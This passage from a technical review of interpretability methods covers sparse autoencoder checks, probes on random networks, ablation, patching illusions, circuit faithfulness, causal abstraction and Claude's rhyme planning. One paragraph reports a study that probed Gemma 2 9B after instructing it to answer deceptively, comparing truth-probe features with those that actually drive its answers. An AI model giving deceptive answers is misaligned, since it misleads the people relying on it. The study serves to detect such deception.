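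In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data built from known features. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, some used much more often than others. All four designs captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee the right features, although the percentages may not carry over to language models, which may not store features as random directions.

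On Gemma, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at, or kept close to, random values. The altered versions scored 0.87 for how well labels fitted features, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. For targeted edits to the model's knowledge, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. In one altered version, the directions could still change substantially during training. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but this lets each one reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. The comparison casts more doubt on the scores than on every feature that autoencoders find.

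The dictionary also depends on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Each dictionary had 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

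In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used such features to examine a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B. They had told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Deleting shared features changed 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%.

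The shared features had a larger effect partly because the researchers had selected them for their influence on the answer. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Even so, most of the features that best matched the probe were not the ones the answer was most sensitive to.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and proposes a similar check, which is to repeat the analysis of a trained neural network on one with random weights.

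*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly reset copies. In one experiment, the probes classified movie reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. A third experiment used probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict latitude and longitude from place names. The probes explained about 45% of the variance using only the word vectors, before any layer had processed them, and still explained about 38% after random layers. Probes on the trained layers did somewhat better, and the difference was statistically significant by the end of the network.

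Probes do well on random networks because these networks scramble their input without destroying the information in it. The word "terrible" still produces a consistent pattern in the activations, which a probe can learn to decode. Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore measures what training added. It doesn't measure what the trained network uses, because that network could rely heavily on information that was already in its word vectors.

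Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders, using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one. Llama then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated the feature. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which left no consistent trace of the word. On the smallest models, trained networks scored higher than random ones.

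Most features in the random networks responded to only one word or a few, at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. Labels can be accurate for both kinds of network, but an accurate label for a feature that responds only to "Dallas" reveals little about what the network has learned to do.

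### Proposing hypotheses and ruling them out

Passive methods work well for proposing hypotheses. If a probe can decode "Texas" from a certain layer, the experimenter has a place to intervene, and a false lead does little harm if the intervention follows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its statistical requirements.

A failed probe can be stronger evidence than a successful one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe would find Texas 95% of the time if Claude reasons in two steps and 80% of the time if Claude recalls Austin directly, because Claude may represent Texas without using it to answer. Success has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so it barely changes the odds. Failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.20, so it cuts the odds of two-step reasoning to a quarter of what they were.

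A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form, so Elazar and colleagues go too far when they write that a model cannot use information that a probe reads only at chance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that had learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated, and did so perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%, although the final step was of the same kind for both. A researcher who looked only at the largest patterns would have found only the simple property. The paper also gives the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

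The safest grounds for ruling out an explanation come from the network's design. In language models like these, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", no activation at the word "state" can depend on Dallas, so the model can't have looked up Texas there.

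## Evidence from removing and replacing parts of a network

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers remove or replace the activation and measure how the output changes. Bee researchers did something similar when they removed the scent from the syrup. These experiments are easy to run on networks, but the results are also easy to overinterpret because they depend on what replaces the missing part and how the rest of the network responds.

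### Four kinds of replacement

To remove a part, a researcher overwrites its activation, and the new value has to come from somewhere. There are four common choices.

| Method | New value | What the part loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | 0 | Its whole contribution, including anything that is the same for every input |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a reference set of inputs | Whatever varies within that set |
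| Resampling ablation | Its value on another input from a reference set | The same, but it gains information about the other input |
| Activation patching | Its value on an input chosen for a known difference | Information about that difference, which it gains in the other input's version |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 2.6 on the Dallas question, 2.4 on the same question about Cleveland, and 2.5 on average over many cities. Setting the activation to zero changes it by 2.6, while replacing it with the average changes it by 0.1 and replacing it with the Cleveland value changes it by 0.2. If later layers depend on this neuron always being near 2.5, zeroing it could ruin the answer even though it carries hardly any information about the city.

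Researchers often measure the effect by the margin between a right and a wrong answer:

margin = logit(right answer) − logit(wrong answer)

effect = margin in the normal run − margin after the intervention

A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so a margin of 3.56 means the right answer is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. If the effect is larger than the original margin, the model now prefers the wrong answer.

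If ablating a part lowers the margin, the part is necessary for the full margin, at least with that replacement value and the rest of the network as it is. A part may have been contributing even if ablating it leaves the margin unchanged, as with either node in the network with two copying nodes.

Researchers make two kinds of sufficiency claim. If they ablate everything outside a circuit and the model still answers correctly, the circuit is sufficient for the task under that ablation. If they patch in a few activations from another prompt and the model gives the other prompt's answer, those activations are sufficient to change the answer. The second claim is weaker because the rest of the network is still running and may perform most of the computation.

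### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small does the indirect-object task. A typical prompt mentions that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name (here "Mary") a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits.

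Zero ablation gave noisy results, so the researchers used mean ablation. They took the averages from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. Such an average still indicates that a name belongs at this point in the sentence, but not which name.

The researchers worked backward from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along its connections to chosen later parts of the network. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass the position of "John" to the end of the prompt, which keeps a third group, the name movers, from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

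With the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the margin. The researchers also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model detects repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. When they added such a sentence, GPT-2 assigned the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John".

But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now copied the right name to the output. This ablation alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly mattered. The researchers guessed that the model had learned this redundancy because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

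The backup heads also show why faithfulness is not enough to choose a circuit. A simpler circuit that left them out came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the two margins. The margins should stay close if the circuit contains everything relevant. They did for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. But a deliberate search for bad cases found removals that made the margins differ by up to 3.09, so even the 26-head circuit is missing something important.

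### Compensation after damage

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, confirmed that the backup heads compensate. On their prompts, ablating the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their normal activations, so that they could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

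They also propose a way to find unknown backup heads. They measure how much ablating each head changes the output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much this effect increases. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the method detects more than a general response to damage.

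The method requires knowing which heads to remove first. It also works less well elsewhere. Across four kinds of mechanism, its rankings agreed only weakly with the compensation that the researchers measured directly (average rank agreement was 0.12, where 1 is perfect).

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup parts are already active before any damage, rather than switching on after it. On their account, many parts constantly oppose another part's signal. When a researcher removes that signal, their opposing effect weakens too, and the output partly recovers.

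Both accounts predict the same outcome when the signal disappears completely, but different outcomes when only part of it is removed. A spare part should stay inactive until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the loss.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for about half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation (a dose of +1) to their activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value (a dose of −1). For 68 of 81 later directions, the contribution to the verdict changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. This is good evidence for a graded response, although the researchers tested the lines only at doses between those used to fit them, where a gentle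 curve would have fit about as well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights.

The figures from Gong and colleagues fit this account, since the backups were already contributing 0.57 before any ablation. Counterweights may not explain everything, though. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from Pythia-410M. Heads that had been suppressing copying almost completely stopped doing so, as expected of counterweights, and backup heads contributed more. But cutting only the direct links from the retrieval heads to the backups did not make the backups contribute more, so at least part of their response must depend on an indirect route. Whatever the mechanism, a small drop after an ablation is weak evidence that the part was unimportant.

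### Twelve neurons and the right controls

The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) uses other models and groups of 12 neurons to examine what such a demonstration establishes.

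In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two options, A and B. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most under zero ablation. Zeroing them lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons looked like part of the mechanism for answering questions about capitals.

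Yavuz then gave the same neurons their values from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The result was almost the same whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one, so the neurons did not seem to carry the letter either. Using their average value also had almost no effect. Their activations were about 2.5 in size and typically differed from the average by only 0.12, so they were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing them had removed a constant that later layers relied on. Selecting neurons by the damage from zeroing favors neurons like these.

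The neurons could still matter by carrying something common to all the questions, such as the fact that the answer should be a letter. Replacing their values with values from other capital questions cannot test for that, because those questions have the same format.

The second study used two-hop questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the bridge entity is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question. In most cases, the model then ranked the bridge entity above the right answer. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

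Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all.

| Model | Questions where patching all 12 changed the preferred answer | Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question | Questions where non-overlapping subsets each sufficed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

The last column covers only questions where the full group had worked. It shows that even if these 12 neurons change the answer, some of them may not be needed, and other neurons might work too.

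The neurons' effects roughly added up, and simple addition can produce non-overlapping subsets, so finding such subsets does not show that each is a separate mechanism. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.4. If the margin is 2, any six neurons are enough to change the answer, so two separate halves can each do it. If the margin is 4, it takes 11, so any two sufficient subsets must overlap, even though the neurons are doing the same thing as before. Consistent with this, non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the exact split may not hold up elsewhere.

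Each control in the two studies tests a different rival explanation.

| Control | Rival explanation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change random neurons in the same layers | Any disturbance of this size changes the answer | Ruled out in both studies |
| Use the neurons' values from other capital questions | The neurons supply a constant, not information about this question | Supported in the first study |
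| Reword the question | The effect depends on the exact wording | Ruled out in both |
| Patch the same neurons on a different two-hop question | The neurons push any two-hop question toward its bridge entity | Mostly ruled out, since the effect was far smaller |
| Patch in values from a different full two-hop question | Wrong values disrupt the answer, whatever they stand for | Partly supported |

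The last control matters most for the claim that patching inserted "Simba". Patching in values from an unrelated two-hop question typically lowered the margin by 85 to 92%, nearly enough to change the answer. Patching from the first step lowered it by 152 to 189% and also raised the logit of the bridge entity. So the matching content probably contributes, but much of the effect comes from disruption. A control using random neurons could not have shown this. Yavuz recommends always adding a content-matched control, which gives the same neurons values from other suitable inputs.

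### Activations that never occur naturally

Zeroing can also push a network into a state that no input would produce. The dose scale used by Ahmad and colleagues puts a number on this:

dose = (new activation − midpoint) / (half the difference between the two normal activations)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 5 and half the difference is 1, so zeroing the neuron gives a dose of (0 − 5)/1 = −5. The experimenter meant to remove the signal for "true" but in effect inserted a signal for "false" five times as strong as the natural one. Mean ablation comes closer to a dose of zero on average, though it can be far off for individual statements.

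*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention, including patching, often produce activations outside the natural range. It notes that some experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiplied features by up to 15. If an intervention that strong changes the model's answer, it may do so through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

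As a remedy, the paper adds a training objective that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. This improved results on artificial tasks, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that the objective reduces all departures from the natural range instead of targeting the harmful ones. That paper uses cases where the right answer is known to test methods for detecting harmful departures.

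The software library *reward-lens* (2026) already includes a simple detector for unusual patched activations. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average natural one, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction, and by default flags distances above 2. It then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. The first rule is crude because this distance grows with the number of dimensions. A natural 64-dimensional activation would typically lie about 8 units from the average if its values follow a bell curve, well above the threshold. The second rule is crude because a large effect may be genuine even if the activation is unusual.

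### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Researchers can also patch a single direction instead of a whole activation vector. They measure how far the activation extends along that direction on each of two inputs, then replace the value from one input with the value from the other, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can produce the expected output for the wrong reason.

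Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units with activations x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit passes x on, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always 0. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5.

| Patched | Hidden units afterward | Output |
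| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Direction mixing the first and second equally | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching either of the first two units alone has no effect. Patching the mixed direction works as well as patching the third unit, because the two inputs differ in the first unit and the patch writes half of that difference into the second. The network never normally carries x along this direction, although the result suggests that it does. The parasite features in Pythia combined two directions in the same way.

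Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in an MLP that lies between the heads that output John's position and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. Patching the direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders lowered the margin by 46.7%. The drop was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. Patching the MLP's entire activation slightly increased the margin.

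By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream lowered the margin by 140.7%, enough to favor the wrong name. The drop was 127.5% after a similar correction and 123.6% when the whole residual stream was patched. The order of the names therefore seems to travel through the residual stream, and the direction in the MLP works mainly by activating a dormant pathway. Misleading directions should be common in MLPs. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect anything later in the network.

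Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can reject correct explanations. They applied it to the third unit of the small network, which is clearly the right one. After they removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, patching gave 1.8 instead of 5.

That number depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled. It is shorter than the original direction, and Wu and colleagues left it that way. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction then gives 5 as well, because the network has only one output and all directions that affect it become identical once the ignored part is removed and the rest is rescaled. The small network therefore can't show whether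 the test is any good. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues' practical objections are stronger. Patching the direction in the MLP changed GPT-2's preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues regard the 4.2% result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of the model contribute to the choice of name, so one that consistently shifts half the margin is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. They also report misleading patches for facts, such as one that makes a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that each of these directions was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only insert one particular answer.

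The two groups agree that such directions are common but disagree about whether to call them illusions or simply facts about the network's geometry. The most useful result for choosing between mechanisms is that patching the whole MLP did not lower the margin. This is strong evidence that the MLP does not normally supply the order of the names. It could still contain two signals that cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this, since almost every MLP in a similar position would then have to contain such a pair.

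### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Like the small XOR networks, a language model can contain many circuits that reproduce its behavior. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the automated search method EAP-IG 30 times on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. It returned 30 different circuits, each the same size as the published one, though some may differ by only a few connections. On average, the circuits gave the full model's answer on 98% of new prompts.

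Researchers usually choose among candidates by faithfulness. Geng and colleagues use this version:

faithfulness = −(average KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's output)

A score of zero is perfect. To compute the score, an experimenter replaces every signal from outside the circuit, and the parts inside receive the replacements as inputs. The researchers call this change in working conditions "context distortion". A circuit might score well because it tolerates the replacements, even if it reproduces the model less well than another circuit.

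To see how often this happens, they compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They counted a pair as misranked if, on new prompts, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the full model's answers less often (or, for one task, gave fewer correct answers). Among circuits found by four search methods in real language models, the score misranked 13 to 24% of pairs with resampling ablation and 38 to 44% with zero ablation.

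Many of these mistakes are small. The researchers also made a separate set of pairs by altering published circuits. When resampling misranked one of these pairs, the median difference in agreement between the two circuits was one percentage point, or about one of the 100 test prompts, so many of the misranked pairs were nearly tied. Zero ablation made larger mistakes, with a median difference of 14 points. On a task where GPT-2 has to choose a year later than a given one, zero ablation misranked over half of the altered pairs, compared with 4% for resampling.

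To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs that the score had misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the overwritten signals to their values in the intact model. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring the signals entering about 5% of the receiving parts was enough.

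This is good evidence that the replacement signals contributed to the mistakes, including 49 of the 50 mistakes under resampling. Those signals came from real prompts, but a signal that is natural in one prompt can still be wrong for another. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair. It would be more informative if compared with how often the same search overturns correct rankings.

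Restoration also cannot replace a better score, because it may give a circuit information that the circuit could not have computed. Geng and colleagues judged which circuit was better by the answers each gave while the rest of the model was still ablated. A circuit can answer correctly under those conditions without being the mechanism that the intact model uses.

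## Interventions on which rival hypotheses predict different outputs

Ablation can show that a part matters, but rival hypotheses often predict that the same parts matter. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it might look up Texas first, or it might recall Austin directly. Both hypotheses predict worse answers after a researcher zeroes the activations at "Dallas". To choose between them, the researcher needs a conflict experiment, in which each hypothesis predicts a different output.

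### The procedure

For a neural network, the design has four steps.

1. Write each hypothesis as a small causal model, which is a short program with an input, an output and at least one intermediate variable.
2. Find two inputs, an original and a source, such that copying the variable's value from the source run into the original run gives a different output under each hypothesis.
3. Run the network on both inputs and copy the activations that should carry the variable from the source run into the original run.
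4. Repeat this with many pairs and count how often each hypothesis predicted the output.

Step 2 doesn't involve the network. A researcher can run the programs on paper, discard every pair of inputs on which the programs agree, and write down the predictions before intervening on any activations.

The usual score for step 4 is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = number of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output / number of swaps

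Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain it with a tiny network that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs, p and q, are 1. The obvious hypothesis is that one internal variable holds p, another holds q, and the output combines them. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

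It outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ carries p. The original input is p = 0, q = 1, and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. If the hypothesis is right, copying h₁ from the source run into the original run should have the same effect as changing p to 1. Both inputs would then be 1, so the hypothesis predicts an output of 1. But h₁ is 0.60 in the source run and h₂ is 0.94 in the original run. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs 0, which shows that h₁ is not simply p.

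The overall score understates this failure. There are 16 ways to pair an original input with a source, and the prediction fails for only this one, so the accuracy is 15/16, or 94%. But a swap that did nothing would score 75%, because in 12 of the 16 pairs copying p doesn't change the correct output. Of the four pairs in which it does, the network gets three right. High accuracy therefore means little unless we know how many of the swaps should change the output, which is a good reason to use only pairs on which the hypotheses disagree.

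### Learning where a variable is

In this example the hypothesis was right and only the location was wrong. The two hidden units hold p and q rotated by 20°. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20°, swaps the first coordinate, and then undoes the rotation, all 16 predictions are correct.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and their coauthors introduced, learns it. The researcher chooses how many coordinates the variable should occupy and starts with an arbitrary rotation. For each pair of inputs, the program swaps the chosen coordinates, compares the network's output with the hypothesis's prediction, and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error. The network's weights stay the same. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many coordinates to use, which researchers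 otherwise have to find by trial and error.

An unrestricted map could make any correct algorithm fit. Even when the map must be a rotation, the search picks the rotation that best supports the hypothesis, so researchers need to test that rotation on pairs not used in the search.

Even with a perfect score, it can be unclear what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues trained one network to read four items and report whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. The search found directions for both comparisons with 100% accuracy. The researchers could not split these directions into representations of the single items, so the network seemed to store the comparisons themselves.

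They also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The search again reached 100%, this time for a variable that records whether one word entails the other. But here the directions did split into one part for each word. Swapping the supposed relation had worked because it swapped the representations of both words. The hypothesis that the model stores the relation and the hypothesis that it stores the two words predict the same output for that swap, but different outputs when only one word is swapped.

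### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests whether a swap changes the output in the predicted way. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests swaps that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a network reads three numbers, and a researcher claims that part A computes whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines them into "at least one is above 3". The researcher also claims that the third number and a fourth part, C, don't matter. If this is right, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3, and C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing tests the hypothesis by working backward from the output and making every kind of replacement the hypothesis permits, all in the same run, with replacement inputs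 chosen at random. If the hypothesis is correct, the network's performance should stay about the same.

This test is severe because it destroys every influence the hypothesis leaves out. If A also encodes how far the first number is above 3, and later parts use that, performance will fall. The test also gives a mechanical way to find conflict experiments. Any swap that one hypothesis permits and a rival forbids qualifies, as long as the rival predicts that the output will change.

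Vague hypotheses pass easily because they rule out little. Redwood Research therefore suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while tracking the score. It also acknowledges that the test cannot eliminate every wrong hypothesis. The test checks only which inputs are interchangeable for a given part of the model. For example, it cannot distinguish the hypothesis that a part represents "the first number is above 3" from the hypothesis that it represents "the first number is 3 or less", because both divide the inputs into the same two groups and so permit the same swaps.

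### How a model remembers who loves what

A simple memory task provides a full example of the procedure. A language model reads a list of what people love (Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea) and then the question "What does Tim love?", which it should answer with "tea". By the last token of the prompt, the model must have gathered information that lets it retrieve the right word from the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compares three hypotheses about what that information is.

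The model could be using the position of the right clause, here the fourth, and taking the item from that clause. It could be using the associated word, "Tim", to look up the matching item. Or it could be using a direct pointer to the word "tea", which it got when it read the name in the question and then follows back to the list.

All three give "tea", and their answers also match on every other question of this form. To tell them apart, the researchers used a source prompt with the same words rearranged. In it, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves, so the right answer is "pie". The researchers then copied the activation at the last token of this prompt into the run on the original prompt.

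| What the activation carries | In the original run | Copied from the source | Predicted answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | fourth clause | second clause | jam |
| Associated word | Tim | Ann | ale |
| Direct pointer | to "tea" | to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | – | – | tea |

As the last row shows, the model should still output "tea" if the activation does not yet carry the information or if the researchers have patched the wrong place.

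They ran such swaps on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival, and tested two of the models on eight more. The lists had up to 20 clauses, most with three items each, as in "John performed rock music on the piano".

In lists of 20, position almost completely determined the answer when the copied position was at the very beginning or end. In the middle of the list, position predicted only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and the other two mechanisms became important. Of these two, the associated word had most of the influence when the requested word came last in its clause, and the pointer had most of it when the requested word came first. Both contributed when the requested word was in the middle.

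The model's design explains part of this pattern. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so in "Tim loves tea" the activations at "Tim" cannot depend on "tea". To answer a later question, "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't find the name by searching for information about "tea" stored at "Tim". It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and retrieve it from there.

Earlier studies had mostly credited position alone. Several of them had tested that hypothesis where it works best, on lists of only two or three clauses. In a list of two, every clause is either first or last.

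Many answers in the middle of the list matched none of the three predictions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked at these separately and found that they clustered around the copied position. A model told to look at the eleventh clause might answer from the tenth or thirteenth. So position was still having an effect, but an imprecise one. The researchers then wrote a combined causal model that gives each item in the list a score:

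score = bell curve around the copied position + bonus if the item matches the copied word + bonus if the copied pointer leads to it

The size of the bonuses and the height and width of the curve were fitted to part of the data from Gemma 2 2B on the music task, and the result was tested on the rest. On a scale where 1 means the predicted probabilities are identical to Gemma's, the combined model scored about 0.95, while a model using only exact position scored 0.44.

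That comparison makes the case for the combined model look stronger than it is. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole list scores 0.50, so exact position loses partly because it always puts all its probability on one answer. With the bell curve but neither of the other mechanisms, position scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for. Much of the improvement therefore comes from letting position be imprecise. The remaining improvement, which is still substantial, is the evidence for the other two mechanisms.

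One remaining rival hypothesis was that the patch had copied the finished answer and not a pointer to it, since "pie" was also the answer to the source prompt. The researchers replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", a word that does not occur in the original prompt. A copied answer would make the model say "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would find no match in the original prompt. The model did not say "cod". It did say "cod" when the researchers patched one layer later, where it had already fetched the answer, which suggests that it was not just avoiding words missing from its prompt. Together, these results support the pointer hypothesis much more strongly than the original swap did.

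Gould's experiment with the lamp had the same structure. The lamp changed only how recruits read the dance, and the patch changes only what a model carries to the end of the prompt. The rival hypotheses predict different stations for the recruits and different words for the model. Both experiments also found mixtures, which varied with the foragers' training in the bees and with the place in the list in the model. A researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without the swap, whereas Gould had to compare different bees. But Gould could calculate from the geometry what the lamp changed. A researcher who copies an activation has to find out what it contains, which is why the experiment with "cod" was necessary.

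### The Dallas question

Lindsey and colleagues followed the same procedure for the swap that made Claude say "Sacramento", taking the features for California from a second run with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the features for "Dallas", the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

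This is good evidence that a route through the state exists and can determine the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much that route normally contributes. The direct link from Dallas presumably still favored "Austin" during the swap, but the California signal, whose strength the researchers had chosen, outweighed it. For some replacements that were not US states, they needed a stronger signal to change the answer. Estimating how much each route normally contributes would require making swaps at natural strength and measuring how far each one moved the margin between the two capitals.

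### Does a model choose its rhyme in advance?

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It may choose "rabbit" before it starts the line and write toward that word, or it may write the line one word at a time and look for a rhyme at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected the second, but they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline token, before the second line had begun.

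Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Claude end the line with "a powerful habit". Suppressing both words and injecting a feature for "green" from another poem made "green" a likely ending. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," for example, Claude wrote "And all the world is wet and green."

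The new endings alone don't show that Claude plans. A model could store the required ending at the newline, write the line without regard to it, and use it only when choosing the last word. Changing the stored ending would then change the line's ending too. The hypotheses' predictions differ more clearly for the words between the newline and the last word.

| Hypothesis | Last word after a change at the newline | Words leading up to it |
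| --- | --- | --- |
| The model writes toward a chosen ending | Changes | Change to suit the new ending |
| The model stores an ending but uses it only at the last word | Changes | Don't suit the new ending any better |
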